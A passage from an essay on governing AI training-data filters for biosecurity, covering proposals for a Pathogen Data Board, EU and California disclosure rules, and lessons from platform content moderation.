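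Bloomfield and colleagues favour an expert panel, partly because of their view of how American science regulates itself. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds much of the country's biological research and also writes many of the rules for it, then leaves universities to apply them. Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral arbiter that neither funds scientists nor is hostile to them. The same reasoning counts against letting AI companies be the only judges of their own training data.

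The proposed Pathogen Data Board would include specialists in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. A scientist would classify a dataset before collecting it, ideally with a simple tool from the board. A local or regional committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline, and the board would examine the most worrying cases itself. The deadline is meant to prevent delays like those at the NIH, where committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request. Some of those committees' decisions also appear arbitrary, and scientists have little chance of appeal.

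The rules would apply to both private and government-funded laboratories. Creating such a board requires an act of Congress, so Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the NIH could write a first version of the rules in the meantime. In *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (2026), a Lawfare podcast, Pannu and Bloomfield discussed enforcing rules through NIH grant conditions. That would be quicker, but it would not bind companies that take no grants. Other countries would need similar rules, because open data can cross borders instantly.

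Standards bodies are better at writing definitions that many organisations can apply consistently. They can also improve a draft by consulting people, as NIST did with its weapons entry. But a body that works in public can't easily use classified information, and one that needs its members' agreement may settle for wording that none of them finds inconvenient.

No candidate does well in every column, so dividing the work would make sense. Government specialists could supply indicators, as the nuclear agency did for Anthropic. An independent panel could define the categories, check the indicators in private and hear objections. Developers could build the classifiers and report how well they work. The Pathogen Data Board would need wider powers for this, because the current proposal covers only new data on pathogens and leaves out ordinary text, chemistry and cybersecurity.

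### Guidance and disclosure since February 2026

Little has appeared since Pannu's remark to help a developer decide which text to remove. The list on the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page, which runs to the end of July 2026, includes briefs on testing models in several languages for weapons and cyber risks and on sharing information about incidents. None of the titles is about which training data to exclude. The forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) classifies safeguards against biological misuse rather than documents. In September, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, still found no clear and consistently applied boundaries around the model capabilities that create the greatest risks. Without agreement on those capabilities, a developer has no settled basis for deciding which documents contribute to them.

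The EU's new disclosure rules require developers to reveal only some of what they do to filter training data. Under the AI Act, companies must publish a summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives the required form. Companies must describe in general terms how they remove illegal content, and the main examples are child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of copyrighted work. They do not have to reveal trade secrets or the details of their methods. A company that removed lawful virology papers could mention this in an optional box at the end, but would not have to.

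The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to comply. Its power to enforce the rule began on 2 August 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by mid-January. By August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39, mostly graded C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness. Some companies wrote that they "may" filter illegal content, so a reader can't tell whether they did. Readers can learn little about weapons filters from the grades, because the researchers designed their 242 measures mainly around copyright, privacy and similar rights, and only 17 concern data processing.

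California's law, AB 2013, took a similar approach. According to *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, developers had to publish documentation of their training data by January 2026, with exemptions for systems used in security, aircraft operation and national defence. They must state whether and why they cleaned or modified the data, which could in principle cover filtering out material about weapons. But in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston criticises the law for not requiring developers to give details about dangerous material, such as information on biological weapons, or how they filtered it.

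The disclosures have been vague. Anthropic reported that it trained Claude on "billions of tokens", which Johnston thinks is too low by a factor of at least ten thousand, but he suspects that Anthropic's disclosure may be the best among its peers. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it compels speech. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that a federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI appealed. The Knight Institute, which campaigns for free speech, filed a brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) arguing that the public needs to know more about how companies build AI systems.

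Lawmakers in both places were thinking mainly about the rights of people whose work or personal details end up in training data. With a short addition, either form could also record whether developers filtered for each kind of weapon and for cyberattacks, who wrote the definitions, and roughly how much text they removed. Disclosing this would not help an attacker much.

### What moderation practice can lend

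Whoever sets hazard categories could learn from platforms, which have spent nearly twenty years applying disputed rules to enormous amounts of material. Some of their procedures would work for hazard categories too, even though the categories themselves are quite different.

The simplest safeguard is to date every version of a category and its classifier. When Jigsaw retrained Perspective, most of its users had no such record. An AI developer should record which version of a category, which classifier and which threshold it used for each model. This matters more for training data than for posts, because a model keeps what it learned under an old rule even after a platform could have switched to a new one.

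Platforms also explain their rules with examples, and moderators learn a lot from the hard cases. *BioShield* (2026), which describes a safety filter for biology chatbots, similarly lists sample questions with a risk score and a reason for each. A question about a patient's cough scores 1 because it serves an ordinary medical purpose, while a question that implies experimenting on a microbe scores 3. A data filter needs examples of documents, such as a weapons history with a technical appendix or a vaccine paper with one worrying paragraph. The filter's developers could publish the examples that narrowly pass and show only trained reviewers the ones that fail.

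Before building a classifier, developers can also test whether reviewers agree, as Dave Willner wanted Facebook's moderators to. Specialists would separately apply the category to the same documents, and developers would count how often their answers match. The low agreement among annotators in *CyberDualEval* suggests that some hazard definitions would fail this test. Even when reviewers agree, those with similar training may all overlook the same danger, so developers would still need to train models with and without the documents to see whether the category picks out the documents that matter.

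Appeals are the hardest content-moderation procedure to apply to decisions about training data. A Facebook user can see that a post has been removed and ask for it to be restored, and in the Sudan case the appeals reached an outside board. AI companies already handle similar complaints about their finished products. Anthropic, for example, publishes reports under the EU's Digital Services Act on moderation and complaints for some features of Claude. But a scientist gets no notice when a developer leaves their paper out of its training data, and may not object to the omission.

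People who need the missing knowledge have the most reason to appeal, such as immunologists who find a new model noticeably worse at their subject. They would be challenging a whole category and could support their case with test results from before and after the filter. If they won, the developer could fairly quickly give them a database of the missing papers or, if it had built the module, a version of the model with it switched on. Otherwise they might have to wait for the next model.
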